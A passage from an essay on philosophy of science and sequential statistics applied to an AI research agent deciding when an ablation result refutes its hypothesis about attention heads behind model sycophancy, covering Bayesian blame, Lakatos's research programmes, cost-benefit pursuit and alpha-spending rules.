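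This answer works for the moon case, but not for the agent's null result. When the rivals explain the result well, the priors alone determine how the blame is divided. Strevens's formula with independent priors treats the hypothesis and the auxiliary symmetrically, so swapping their priors of 0.9 and 0.6 also swaps their posteriors, to 0.13 for the hypothesis and 0.78 for the auxiliary. Mayo's charge is therefore strongest in the kind of experiment that an ablating agent runs most often.

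The method also lets an agent's confidence in its hypothesis affect its verdict on the auxiliaries, a problem Mayo illustrated with her eclipse example. Suppose an enthusiastic agent gives its hypothesis a prior of 0.9 and keeps 0.7 for the auxiliaries. After the null result, its probability for the hypothesis falls to 0.73, and it puts the chance of a fault in the experiment at 81% without having looked at any head's output. With a prior of 0.5 for the hypothesis, the same agent would have put the chance of a fault at 46%.

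Bayesians reply that this is correct reasoning if the 0.9 is well founded. Someone whose kitchen scales read half a kilogram for a litre of water should suspect the scales. But astronomers had tested Newton's theory for well over a century, while the agent may have thought of its hypothesis a few minutes ago. So on their view, the agent has to show where a high prior came from.

Bayesians also appeal to the history of science. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach argued that Bayes's theorem must be essentially correct as a model of how scientists assign blame because it reproduces the verdicts they have reached. Mayo answers that reproducing those verdicts doesn't support an account that could reproduce any verdict, given suitable probabilities. She is right, and some Bayesians no longer rest their case on history. Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*,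 defends the approach mainly for its help in assessing current research.

Two of Mayo's other objections are weaker against an agent than against a historian. She points out that philosophers have to imagine what odds scientists would have given before they knew the result, but an agent can write down its odds before it runs the experiment. Like the philosopher Wesley Salmon, she also doubts that anyone can say how probable a result would be if a theory were false, because that probability depends on every alternative, including those nobody has thought of. This was a serious difficulty in the moon case, but it is a mild one for a null result, since nearly every alternative to "these heads cause it" predicts that removing the heads will change little.

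### When a belief can survive any anomaly

*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) uses Strevens's formula to explain why people keep beliefs that the evidence seems to contradict. Gershman argues that a perfectly rational reasoner could do the same under certain conditions, although psychologists often attribute this behavior to bias or wishful thinking.

A central belief keeps most of its probability after a failed prediction only if the reasoner holds it much more firmly than the auxiliary assumption that connects it to the evidence. If the belief has a prior of 0.99 and the auxiliary 0.5, the failure lowers the belief only to 0.98. The reasoner must also have replacement auxiliaries that would explain the anomaly. Gershman assumes that a few candidates hold most of the probability, and that each makes the result either nearly certain or nearly impossible. Once the result is observed,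 the candidates that fit it gain the probability lost by those that do not. If the candidates made the result only moderately likely, the central belief would lose more.

Even then, enough anomalies can overturn the belief. Suppose the rivals predict each anomaly, and each time the reasoner has to give up a new auxiliary with a prior of 0.5. Every anomaly then halves the belief's odds, so a belief that began at a probability of 0.99 falls below one half at the seventh. The belief can survive an unlimited series only if it explains the anomalies, on average, at least as well as its rivals do. Newton's theory nearly met this condition in Dorling's example, where the anomaly reduced its odds by only 3%.

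Conspiracy theories seem to meet the condition because their defenders always have a new assumption that fits the facts perfectly, and an AI agent can produce such assumptions just as easily. Gershman describes an ad hoc assumption as one with a high likelihood and a low prior, so a perfect fit to the data does not make it probable. This protects the agent only if it assigns the prior it would have given before seeing the result. If it invents "other heads took over" after the failure and gives that a prior of 0.5 because it explains the failure so well, it counts the same evidence twice.

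Gershman also gives a case where suspicion of an auxiliary was justified. In the 1920s two laboratories disagreed about whether certain materials gave off particles under radioactive bombardment. Hans Pettersson's assistants saw flashes on a screen and Ernest Rutherford's did not. James Chadwick then showed that Pettersson's assistants reported flashes at the same rate when no particles could have been there. Rutherford's side could have explained the flashes away by assuming the observers were careless, but Chadwick tested that assumption.

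Gershman sets aside whether Bayesian reasoning is the right standard, and thinks that people almost certainly do not follow it exactly. The analysis still shows that keeping a hypothesis despite contrary evidence is not by itself a sign of faulty reasoning. A reader needs the agent's priors to tell whether it defended its hypothesis reasonably or started out so confident that no evidence could change its verdict.

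### What the agent needs before it can write "refuted"

Mayo notes that Bayesians need a further rule to turn a posterior probability into a decision, such as accepting a theory when its posterior is high enough or choosing the option with the best expected outcome. For an agent, the natural rule is to record a hypothesis as refuted once its posterior falls below a threshold.

The losses from the two possible mistakes justify the threshold. Let F be the loss from recording a true hypothesis as refuted, and K the loss from leaving a false one open. If p is the posterior probability that the hypothesis is true, writing "refuted" has an expected loss of p × F, and leaving the question open has an expected loss of (1 − p) × K. The agent should write "refuted" when the first is smaller, which happens when p is below K/(K + F). The threshold is 5% if a false refutation is 19 times as bad as an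 unnecessary open question, and 20% if it is 4 times as bad. An agent that works alone on a small problem might reasonably choose 20%, but 5% or less is more sensible where many agents rely on the same log.

Such a threshold limits the share of rejected hypotheses that are true, whereas beta is the share of true hypotheses that the agent rejects. If the agent's probabilities are well calibrated, so that claims it holds at 5% are true 5% of the time, a 5% threshold means that at most one in twenty of the hypotheses it lists as refuted are true. A reader of the log wants to know this share, but its accuracy depends on the priors.

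The posterior for the hypothesis after a null result, by Strevens's formula, depends on both priors:

| Prior for the hypothesis | Auxiliaries hold: 0.5 | Auxiliaries hold: 0.7 | Auxiliaries hold: 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

The last column shows the result for seven independent assumptions, each with a probability of 99%. Even then, an agent with a prior of 0.5 would still give the hypothesis a probability above 5%. To get below 5%, it would need about 99.2% confidence in each assumption. Small doubts about many assumptions add up, so a Bayesian agent with a strict threshold will rarely be able to refute a hypothesis with one unchecked experiment.

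Checking the auxiliaries quickly changes how blame is divided. The agent that gave its hypothesis a probability of 0.23 after the null result could run a positive control that succeeds 95% of the time if the auxiliaries hold and 20% of the time if one of them fails. If the control succeeds, the hypothesis's probability falls to 0.08, which would count as refuted at a threshold of 0.20 but not at 0.05. If the control fails, the probability rises to 0.47, close to its starting value. Mayo and the Bayesians thus recommend much the same experiment, but they disagree about whether the agent may draw any conclusion before running it.

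The priors can also guide the choice of check. Suppose the agent is 98% sure of each of six assumptions but only 80% sure that no other part of the model takes over from the missing heads. The chance that all seven hold is again about 0.7. After the null result, the probability that another part took over rises from 20% to 31%, while the probability that any one of the other assumptions is false rises from 2% to 3%. The agent should first test whether another part took over, unless that test takes much more work than the others.

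To divide blame this way, the agent must log a prior for the hypothesis and one for each auxiliary assumption before the experiment. The priors for the auxiliaries should be conditional on the hypothesis being true, because other heads can take over the work only if the chosen heads were doing it. If the assumptions are connected, the agent needs to multiply conditional probabilities. For example, one bug may switch off the wrong heads and also spoil the scoring. The agent should also keep some probability for faults not on its list. Hartmann observes that standard Bayesian reasoning has no prior for a theory nobody has proposed, and the same is true of an unforeseen bug.

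Past experiments are the best source for these numbers. If one in ten of an agent's completed ablations turned out to have a coding fault, 0.9 is a better prior that the next one is free of such faults than the agent's own impression of its code. The prior for a hypothesis can come from the share of similar hypotheses that later survived thorough tests. If at most one of the three to five hypotheses that Haklay and colleagues' agent lists in a round can be right, their priors must average no more than a third, so giving each of them 0.8 would be an arithmetical mistake.

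A new agent in a new field has no such record, so its priors will be partly guesswork. It can log the factor by which the result multiplied the odds (0.3 in the running example) next to the posterior, so that a reader who doubts the prior can apply the factor to a different one. Two readers who start at 0.2 and 0.8 will disagree about whether a factor of 0.3 refutes the hypothesis, but if further checks bring the factor down to 0.01, both will put the hypothesis below 5%. A program can do the arithmetic, so the verdict need not depend on whether a language model revises its beliefs correctly.

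## The view that a line of work should be judged by its record

A Bayesian agent can update its confidence after every experiment, but each update concerns one hypothesis and one result. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought this was too little to judge by, because scientists usually respond to a failed prediction by changing an assumption and trying again. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) proposed judging the whole series of changes, which he called a research programme.

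### The core and the protective belt

All the theories in a programme share a few central claims, the "hard core". A "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions surrounds the core. When a prediction fails, researchers keep the core and change an assumption in the belt. A good programme also includes a plan for improving the belt. Newton, for example, began with a single planet and a fixed sun, treating both as points. He knew that this model was false and roughly what would have to replace it.

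Lakatos calls a research programme theoretically progressive if every new version predicts something that its predecessor did not, and empirically progressive if some of these predictions come true. A programme degenerates if its new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos requires a new prediction every time but only occasional success, because he wants researchers to be free to persist with a programme despite some failures.

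Lakatos uses an invented story to show how much room this view leaves for defending a theory. A planet strays from the orbit calculated with Newton's theory, so an astronomer proposes that a small unseen planet is pulling on it. Telescopes find nothing, and the astronomer suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the small planet. A satellite finds no cloud, and the astronomer blames the theory behind the satellite's instruments. Lakatos accepts every step, because each proposal makes a claim someone can check, and any success would count as a triumph for Newton's theory.

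The real cases of Neptune and Vulcan show what Lakatos's two conditions add to Popper's rule on rescues. Both proposals satisfied that rule and were theoretically progressive, but only Neptune was empirically progressive, so Lakatos's criterion could separate them only after astronomers had looked. The failure to find Vulcan did not make Newton's whole programme a degenerating one, because the programme had many successes elsewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory during the decades when they could not explain Mercury's orbit, even though the theory turned out to be wrong.

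Lakatos calls any theory that conflicts with an accepted result "refuted", and in that sense he thinks all theories are refuted from birth. Eliminating a theory is a separate step, and it is closer to what an agent does when it records a hypothesis as refuted. He allows this step only when a better theory is available, one that explains more and has made new predictions that came true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he may not always have held to this, since he seemed willing to give up Marxism without naming a replacement. Mechanistic hypotheses are causal theories, and Rubin (2025) points out that Lakatos's approach can deal with such theories but has to concede that logic cannot refute them.

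### Which hypotheses deserve a defence

Newton's theory already had a long record of success when Uranus was found to deviate from its predicted orbit, while an automated agent's hypothesis may have none. The psychologist Paul Meehl thought researchers should try harder to save a theory with a better record. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), he accepts Lakatos's strategy of protecting the core, but considers it irrational to go to that trouble unless the theory "already has money in the bank". A theory builds up this record by correctly predicting things that would be a strange coincidence if it were false.

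A theory earns more credit for precise predictions than for vague ones. Correctly naming the five rainy days in April is a much greater achievement for a weather theory than correctly predicting that it will rain at some point that month. Meehl therefore compares the size of an error with the range of results that were possible beforehand. Suppose an agent predicts that an ablation will lower the sycophancy rate from 60%. Sixty of the hundred possible percentage points would satisfy that prediction. If the agent instead predicts a rate between 35% and 45%, only ten would, and even a near miss at 47% is more impressive than a success for the vague prediction.

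Vague predictions are especially easy to satisfy when most variables are related to each other. Meehl and a colleague tested every pair in a set of psychological and social variables and found a statistically significant relation in 92% of them. One was between the workshop courses that boys preferred at school and the branch of the Lutheran church they belonged to. Similarly, removing almost any part of a language model can change many outputs slightly, so an agent that predicts only "some change" will often be right even if its hypothesis is false.

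An agent that applied Meehl's condition strictly would abandon most of its hypotheses at the first failure. That would be too harsh on new ideas, since Newton's theory conflicted with many observations when it first appeared, before it had built up its record. But Meehl's condition concerns how much effort a theory deserves, and a new hypothesis can deserve a little effort without deserving a long defence. Checking whether the code switched off the right heads doesn't count as defending a hypothesis, so the agent should run that check on any hypothesis, whatever its record.

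### Two responses to the same failed ablation

Take the 500-conversation result from the running example, a fall from 60% to 58% that rules out the predicted 10 points. The core is the claim that the chosen heads carry the user's opinion, and the belt contains all the auxiliary assumptions. Imagine that the agent keeps the core and revises the belt three times:

| New assumption | New prediction | Result |
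|---|---|---|
| Five later heads, which the agent names, take over when the original heads are off | With both sets off, the rate is 35–45%; with only the later five off, it stays above 55% | 43% and 58% |
| The heads matter only when the user states an opinion | If the agent copies their output from a conversation with a stated false answer into one without, the model gives that answer at least 20% of the time | 3% |
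| The heads write the opinion at several places in the text, and the agent had copied only the last | If the agent copies the output at all these places, the model gives the false answer at least 20% of the time | 26% |

The agent made the second revision after finding that the double ablation had no effect when users only asked "Are you sure?". By itself, this revision weakens the hypothesis, which now covers fewer conversations. Lakatos would still accept it because it came with a new prediction. That prediction failed, but the next succeeded, so the programme is progressive on both counts. The programme would also satisfy Meehl, because if the heads had nothing to do with sycophancy, it would be odd for switching off both sets to remove 17 points when switching off either one alone has little effect.

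Suppose a different agent also blames the same failure on other heads taking over, but does not name any. It switches off twenty more heads, and the rate stays at 59%. It then decides that its ablation method leaves some of the opinion signal in place, tries another method, and gets 60%. Finally, it concludes that the test conversations do not trigger this mechanism, and restricts the hypothesis to "some conversations".

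Any of these explanations could be true, but the agent offered each one to explain a result it had already seen, and it never predicted a new result. After three revisions, its hypothesis rules out less than it did at first, so the programme is degenerating.

### A rule the agent can count

Lakatos wanted to explain the history of science and gave no numbers, but an agent can turn his criterion into a log. For every revision, it would record:

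1. the core claim, in the same words each time, so that it cannot drift;
2. the assumption that the agent changed, and its replacement;
3. a result that the new version predicts and the old one did not, with the probability of that result if the core is false;
4. whether the prediction succeeded or failed, or the experiment was inconclusive.

A prediction counts as risky if that probability is at most, say, 5%. The agent continues as long as each of its last three revisions came with a risky prediction and at least one of those predictions succeeded. Otherwise it sets the hypothesis aside. The agent in the table continues because it made three revisions, each with a risky prediction, and two of the predictions succeeded. The other agent made no risky predictions in its three revisions, so it stops.

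The 5% limit matters because a false hypothesis sometimes makes a correct prediction by luck. With a 20% chance of success each time, it would succeed at least once in three independent attempts 49% of the time. With a 5% chance, it would do so 14% of the time, and would succeed twice or more less than 1% of the time. Agents that revise quickly make this problem worse, because a false hypothesis that goes through twenty revisions, each with a 5% chance of a lucky success, has a 64% chance of at least one. The log should therefore show every revision, not only the successful ones. Lakatos's tolerance for occasional success suited a science in which each attempt took years, but it is too lenient for an agent that makes several attempts a day.

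The agent also needs a rule for results it already has. Lakatos at first counted a predicted fact as new only if it was unknown at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he later accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact also counts if the core was not devised to explain it. This let Mercury's orbit count in favour of general relativity, which Einstein had built to solve other problems. For an agent, the amendment means that old data can test a new revision if the agent did not use those data to come up with it. This is easier to check if the log lists which results the agent had read before it proposed the revision.

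If a hypothesis fails this rule, the agent has reason to set it aside but not to record it as refuted. On Lakatos's terms, a hypothesis is refuted only when there is a better rival, however many of its revisions have failed. Suppose another agent shows that a different component causes the sycophancy, predicts new results from this claim, and finds them. If the rival also explains everything the original hypothesis got right, the original has no support left, and the agent can record it as refuted.

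### Feyerabend's objection

Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend thought that the criterion was useless as a guide to action. A programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover, so the criterion never requires anyone to stop unless someone sets a time limit. But whatever the limit, Feyerabend asks in *Consolations for the Specialist*, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Setting a limit would also make Lakatos repeat the fault he found in Popper, which was to condemn theories too early.

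A case from chemistry supports Feyerabend's worry. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5, and Prout's supporters blamed impurities. After decades of better purification, Jean Stas concluded in 1860 that the idea had no foundation. Early in the twentieth century, Ernest Rutherford's school found that chemists had wrongly assumed chemical methods could separate any two pure elements. Their chlorine was a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, that behave almost identically in chemical reactions.

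Lakatos's own circle also misjudged a programme by applying this criterion. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's help, judged that explaining group differences in IQ by environment was a degenerating programme. In 1987 James Flynn reported large rises in IQ from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme became the stronger one.

Lakatos answered Feyerabend by distinguishing appraisal from advice. He held that a philosopher can judge that a programme is doing badly without telling anyone to leave it, as long as those who stay admit its failures. Feyerabend replied that a standard nobody has to act on is little different from no standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Lakatos's writings contain no developed answer and that the problem remains open.

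When someone asks why an agent with a limited budget doesn't wait a little longer, a better answer is that the next experiment would be more useful on another hypothesis. The agent can say this without claiming that the current hypothesis is false. Lakatos suggests this answer in a footnote about Prout, where he says that setbacks lead most scientists to shelve a programme and join one that offers easier successes, but that this does not eliminate the programme. A time limit need not be an arbitrary way to allocate a budget, even though it is an arbitrary test of truth.

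For human scientists, losing funding can end a research programme, because people move to other fields and laboratories close. An agent can resume a shelved hypothesis much more easily if its log contains the code, the results, and a condition for reopening the hypothesis, such as a better method of ablation. Without such a log, hypotheses disappear without being tested to a conclusion. Meehl described this pattern in psychology in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), where he wrote that theories were neither refuted nor confirmed but faded away as people lost interest. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built lets a hypothesis disappear in this way when it leaves it off its next list without explanation.

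### Accepting a hypothesis and pursuing it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, which means working on it. He argued that scientists should accept the research tradition that has solved the most important problems so far, but can reasonably pursue a younger one that is solving problems faster. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990) sets out and criticises Laudan's criterion for pursuit, that it is rational to work on the tradition with the highest rate of progress. One gap in this criterion for an agent is that the rate of past progress does not include how much effort the next result would take or how much it would matter.

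A small calculation can include both. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true, s the chance that the next round of work will establish it if it is true, V the value of establishing it, and C the cost of the work. The expected gain from continuing is

> p × s × V − C

Here are two invented cases, in which the agent has put a dollar value on each finding:

| Hypothesis | p | s | V | C | Expected gain |
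|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These heads cause sycophancy in one small, outdated model | 0.8 | 0.7 | $1,500 | $1,000 | −$160 |
| One shared signal causes sycophancy in most large models | 0.1 | 0.6 | $10,000 | $200 | +$400 |

The agent should set aside the hypothesis about the small model and continue with the one about large models, even though the first is probably true and the second is probably false. More work on the small-model hypothesis is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 95% sure of it, whereas a probability above 3.3% is enough for the other.

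The calculation leaves out the value of a reliable negative result, which could save other agents from repeating the work. The agent can add a term for this by multiplying the probability that the hypothesis is false, the chance of refuting it if it is false, and the value of a refutation. If the small-model hypothesis had a 50% chance of being refuted when false, and a refutation were worth $500, the term would add only $50.

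These limits are separate from the threshold for recording a refutation. If the probability of the large-model hypothesis fell to 4%, a Bayesian agent with a 5% threshold would record it as refuted, even though one more experiment would still have an expected gain of $40. The agent should then state in its log that it is continuing because the experiment is cheap and the possible finding valuable, so that nobody mistakes its persistence for confidence in the hypothesis.

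The record of revisions helps the agent estimate p and s. Each risky prediction that fails should lower its estimate of p, and a long series of inconclusive experiments should lower its estimate of s. An agent that never revises these estimates can always calculate that one more attempt is worthwhile.

### An agent that did not notice its own slowdown

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed one agent for about ten weeks as it tried to improve an image-recognition network. It tested roughly a hundred changes, one at a time. If a change raised accuracy above the best result so far, the agent kept it; otherwise, the agent reversed it. The first phase covered 42 hypotheses, which Safdar and Saadeldin divide into three periods:

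| Hypotheses | Accepted | Average gain per accepted change | Average gain per hypothesis tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 4 of 6 | 5.71 points | 3.8 points |
| 7–13 | 5 of 7 | 0.32 points | 0.23 points |
| 14–42 | 6 of 29 | 0.17 points | 0.04 points |

The last column, which is calculated from the other two, is close to Laudan's rate of progress. It fell about a hundredfold, yet the agent kept proposing small changes to the settings. Some of the agent's late gains may have been noise. A gain of 0.17 points means 17 more correct images in 10,000, and the agent never chose to repeat its training runs with different random seeds to see how much the results varied.

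The agent's best design in this phase came from hypothesis 30, so the last twelve hypotheses brought no improvement. A rule to review the direction after ten failures in a row would have prompted a review after hypothesis 40. Statisticians who fix error rates in advance have a formal version of this, called a futility rule. The agent had no such rule, and the run of failures ended only when the researchers intervened.

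Instead of stopping the agent, the researchers gave it access to published research, let it change the network's code, and required it to ground its proposals in earlier work. The share of hypotheses that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%. Much of the problem had been the kind of change the agent was trying, so its long run of failures did not show that the design had reached its limit. An agent that studies mechanisms could make the same mistake by ablating one set of attention heads after another when it needs a different kind of experiment.

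In the final phase, after its best result, the agent tried five close variations, and all of them failed. It noted that it needed to switch to a fundamentally different approach, but then proposed another variation of the same design. Safdar and Saadeldin blame the workflow for most of this caution, since an agent that must beat the current best result at every step has little reason to try anything bold. They ended the project after 18 hypotheses in that phase, two of which the agent had accepted.

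This is weak evidence about how often agents get stuck, because it comes from a single run in which the researchers changed several things at once and the agent was searching for a better design, not testing an explanation. It does show that an agent can describe its own lack of progress and continue anyway, which is a reason to have a program count the failures and trigger the review.

The same project shows why a failed idea should stay open to another attempt. On the first set of images, accuracy rose by 0.68 points when the agent stopped training the network on blends of two images, but on a harder set, with a larger network, it rose by 0.77 points when the agent brought the blends back. The agent had carried the old setting over without checking it, and retested it only after the researchers told it to retune its training. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend that agents record the conditions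 under which they established each finding, and repeat the most important tests when those conditions change.

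## The view that error rates should be fixed before the first experiment

An agent that judges by severity, by probability or by a programme's record has to interpret each result after seeing it. *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, published in 1933 by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, proposed choosing a rule first and judging it by how often it would lead to mistakes. They doubted that probability alone could show whether a particular hypothesis was true, but thought it could supply a rule of behaviour which ensures that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong".

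Such a rule rejects a hypothesis when a number calculated from the data passes a limit. For a given amount of data, moving the limit to make one kind of error rarer makes the other more common. Neyman and Pearson compared choosing the limit to Laplace's problem of how many judges must vote against a prisoner to convict him. The answer depends on the punishment and on the danger from released criminals, so they left the balance between the two errors to the investigator. An agent that sets alpha at 5% and beta at 10% treats false support as the worse error.

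An agent can apply the same rule to hundreds of ablations, so long-run error rates that may seem abstract to a scientist running one experiment help predict what share of the agent's log entries will be wrong. That share also depends on how many of the hypotheses are true. Suppose an agent tests 100 hypotheses with an alpha of 5% and a beta of 10%. If 10 of them are true, it will refute about 86, of which one is true. If 70 are true, it will refute about 36, of which seven are true.

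### How repeated looks inflate false support

These rates assume that the agent analyses its data once. Agents, like people, prefer to look earlier and stop if the result is already clear. The statistician Stuart Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the effect of testing at the 5% level after each of several equal batches of data and stopping at the first significant result:

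| Number of looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of false support | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% |

Five independent experiments, each tested at the 5% level, would give a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Testing a single experiment five times as its data accumulate gives a lower chance, 14%, because each test reuses the earlier data. With unlimited tests the chance reaches 100%, so an agent that kept testing could eventually find support for any hypothesis. Pocock's figures are for two-sided tests, which count a change in either direction.

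Pocock also surveyed 40 cancer trials. Investigators had analysed the results midway in 33 of them, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) showed how to check the results after every observation and still limit both error rates. His method, the sequential probability ratio test, compares two exact hypotheses. In the running example, suppose the 60% baseline is known and the agent tests conversations one at a time with the heads off. The model will agree with a false claim 60% of the time if the heads are irrelevant and 40% of the time if the agent's hypothesis is right.

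The agent keeps a running ratio, which is the probability of all the answers so far under the 40% rate divided by their probability under the 60% rate. It starts at 1. An answer that resists the user has a probability of 0.6 under the first rate and 0.4 under the second, so it multiplies the ratio by 1.5. An answer that agrees with the user divides the ratio by 1.5. The agent stops when the ratio reaches either of two limits:

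> Support the hypothesis if the ratio is at least (1 − beta)/alpha = 0.90/0.05 = 18
>
> Refute it if the ratio is at most beta/(1 − alpha) = 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.105

Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* gives the reasoning behind these limits. Every series of answers that ends with the ratio at 18 or above is at least 18 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if the heads are irrelevant. This also holds for all such series combined, so the chance of support when the hypothesis is true is at least 18 times the chance of false support. Since the first chance cannot exceed 1, the second cannot exceed 1/18, or 5.6%. By the same argument, the lower limit keeps the chance of false refutation below about 10.5%. The exact error rates can differ slightly from the planned ones because the ratio usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it.

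Only the difference between the two counts matters here. When resisting answers lead by seven, the ratio is 17.1, just short of the upper limit, and a lead of eight brings it to 25.6. When agreeing answers lead by five, the ratio is 0.13, and a lead of six brings it to 0.088, below the lower limit. The agent therefore supports the hypothesis when resisting answers lead by eight and refutes it when agreeing answers lead by six. Because the ratio overshoots both limits, the actual error rates are lower than planned, at 3.6% for false support and 8.5% for false refutation.

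On average, the agent needs about 28 conversations if the heads are irrelevant and 34 if the hypothesis is true. A fixed-sample test needs about 52 for an alpha of 5% and a beta of 10%, or about 61 to match the lower error rates that the sequential test achieves. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average when one of the two hypotheses is true.

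In *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) calculated the saving for an idealised version in which data arrive continuously. When alpha and beta are equal, the sequential test saves between 36% and 75% of the sample on average, and 51% when both are 5%. Even a 70% saving requires an error rate of about two in ten million. For an alpha of 5% and a beta of 10%, their formulas give a saving of 53% if the heads are irrelevant and 45% if the hypothesis is true, close to the figures in the example.

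The test is less reliable if the true rate lies between the two hypotheses. If switching off the heads lowers sycophancy to 50%, the agent will refute the hypothesis 57% of the time, even though it had decided that a fall of 10 points would still count in the hypothesis's favor. It must therefore test 60% against 50%, the smallest effect of interest, instead of against the 40% it expects. A resisting answer then multiplies the ratio by only 1.25, and an agreeing one divides it by 1.2. The agent needs roughly 100 conversations if the heads are irrelevant and 120 if the rate is 50%, compared with about 209 for a fixed sample.

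The test can also take long when the true rate is between the two rates being tested. If the true rate is 50%, the original test of 60% against 40% takes 48 conversations on average, and about one run in ten takes more than 100. With both error limits at 1%, the average would be 144, more than the roughly 130 that a fixed test needs.

Speed also makes an undetected fault more dangerous. If a bug leaves the heads on, the original test will refute the hypothesis 96% of the time, after an average of 28 conversations.

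### Looking after each batch

Agents usually run conversations in batches, and most experiments compare two conditions without a known baseline. Group sequential designs suit this case because the agent plans a few looks at the data and requires stronger evidence at each one than it would for a single test at the 5% level.

Pocock's method uses the same level at every look. For five looks it is 0.0158, which keeps the overall chance of false support at 5%. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed limits that start out very strict and loosen as data accumulate. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) gives their formula. If K is the planned number of looks, the test statistic at look j must reach c × √(K/j), where c is a constant chosen to give the right overall alpha. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* lists the resulting levels, and from them we can work out roughly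 how large a fall in sycophancy the agent would need to see:

| Look | Conversations per condition | Pocock level | Fall needed | O'Brien–Fleming level | Fall needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0158 | 16.7 points | 0.000005 | 31.6 points |
| 2 | 200 | 0.0158 | 11.8 | 0.0013 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.0158 | 9.7 | 0.0085 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.0158 | 8.4 | 0.0228 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.0158 | 7.5 | 0.0417 | 6.3 |

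A single two-sided test after 500 conversations would require a fall of 6.1 points, so the O'Brien–Fleming design requires only a slightly larger fall at the final look. Pocock's design makes early stopping easier but requires a noticeably larger fall at the end. According to *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* (2025), the O'Brien–Fleming pattern is the most common choice in trials with one outcome. Doctors want to see a large effect before a trial stops early, because stopping early leaves them with less information about benefits and risks. An agent that stops early likewise has less data for checking its auxiliary assumptions.

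The choice between Pocock's method and the O'Brien–Fleming method can change a trial's conclusion. Pocock reanalysed a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five looks at the data. At the last look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other (p ≈ 0.039). This p-value was above his threshold of 0.0158, so he called the result interesting but inconclusive. The O'Brien–Fleming threshold at that look is 0.0417, so the same result would have been significant. An investigator who chose the method after seeing the data could therefore have picked the one that gave the conclusion they wanted.

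### Spending alpha

Both designs assume a fixed number of looks, but an agent's schedule may change when a server fails or a batch finishes early. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this problem with a spending function, which specifies how much of alpha the agent may have used by the time it has collected a fraction t of its planned maximum sample. The function starts at zero, never decreases, and reaches alpha when t is 1.

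Two common functions give limits similar to the older designs. For a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall, *A studentized permutation test in group sequential designs* (2024) gives them as

> O'Brien–Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)
>
> Pocock type: α(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability α/2. For an alpha of 5%, z is 1.96. A third option, linear spending, uses the budget in proportion to the data. The agent may have spent these amounts by each point:

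| Share of the maximum sample | O'Brien–Fleming type | Linear | Pocock type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 60% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

If the agent first looks at 40% of the sample and uses the Pocock-type function, it may declare support when the p-value is at most 0.026. At 60%, the function allows another 0.9 percentage points of false-positive error. Software finds the second limit such that irrelevant heads would miss the first limit and then cross the second 0.9% of the time. If a failed server delays the first look until 50%, the agent puts 0.5 into the formula and gets a p-value limit of 0.031.

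*Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* (1996) demonstrates the method with data from a trial of propranolol in 3,837 people who had recently had a heart attack. A monitoring board met six times at uneven intervals, and the test statistic for a difference in deaths was 1.68, 2.24, 2.37, 2.30, 2.34 and 2.82 at those meetings. An ordinary test with a limit of 1.96 would have stopped the trial at the second meeting, in October 1979. With linear spending over the planned four years, the limits were 2.53, 2.61, 2.57, 2.47, 2.43 and 2.38, so the statistic first exceeded its limit at the sixth meeting, in October 1981.

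Investigators can measure t by elapsed time or by the amount of data, but either way they need to know the total. The designers of the heart trial expected 628 deaths, but a later estimate was about 400. The 318 deaths recorded by the sixth meeting were about half of the first figure and four fifths of the second. An agent has an easier task because it can decide how many conversations to run.

### Why alpha spending cannot refute a hypothesis

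These alpha-spending methods all limit how often the agent finds support for a false hypothesis. If the agent reaches its last planned analysis without crossing a boundary, it may conclude only that the hypothesis has not gained support.

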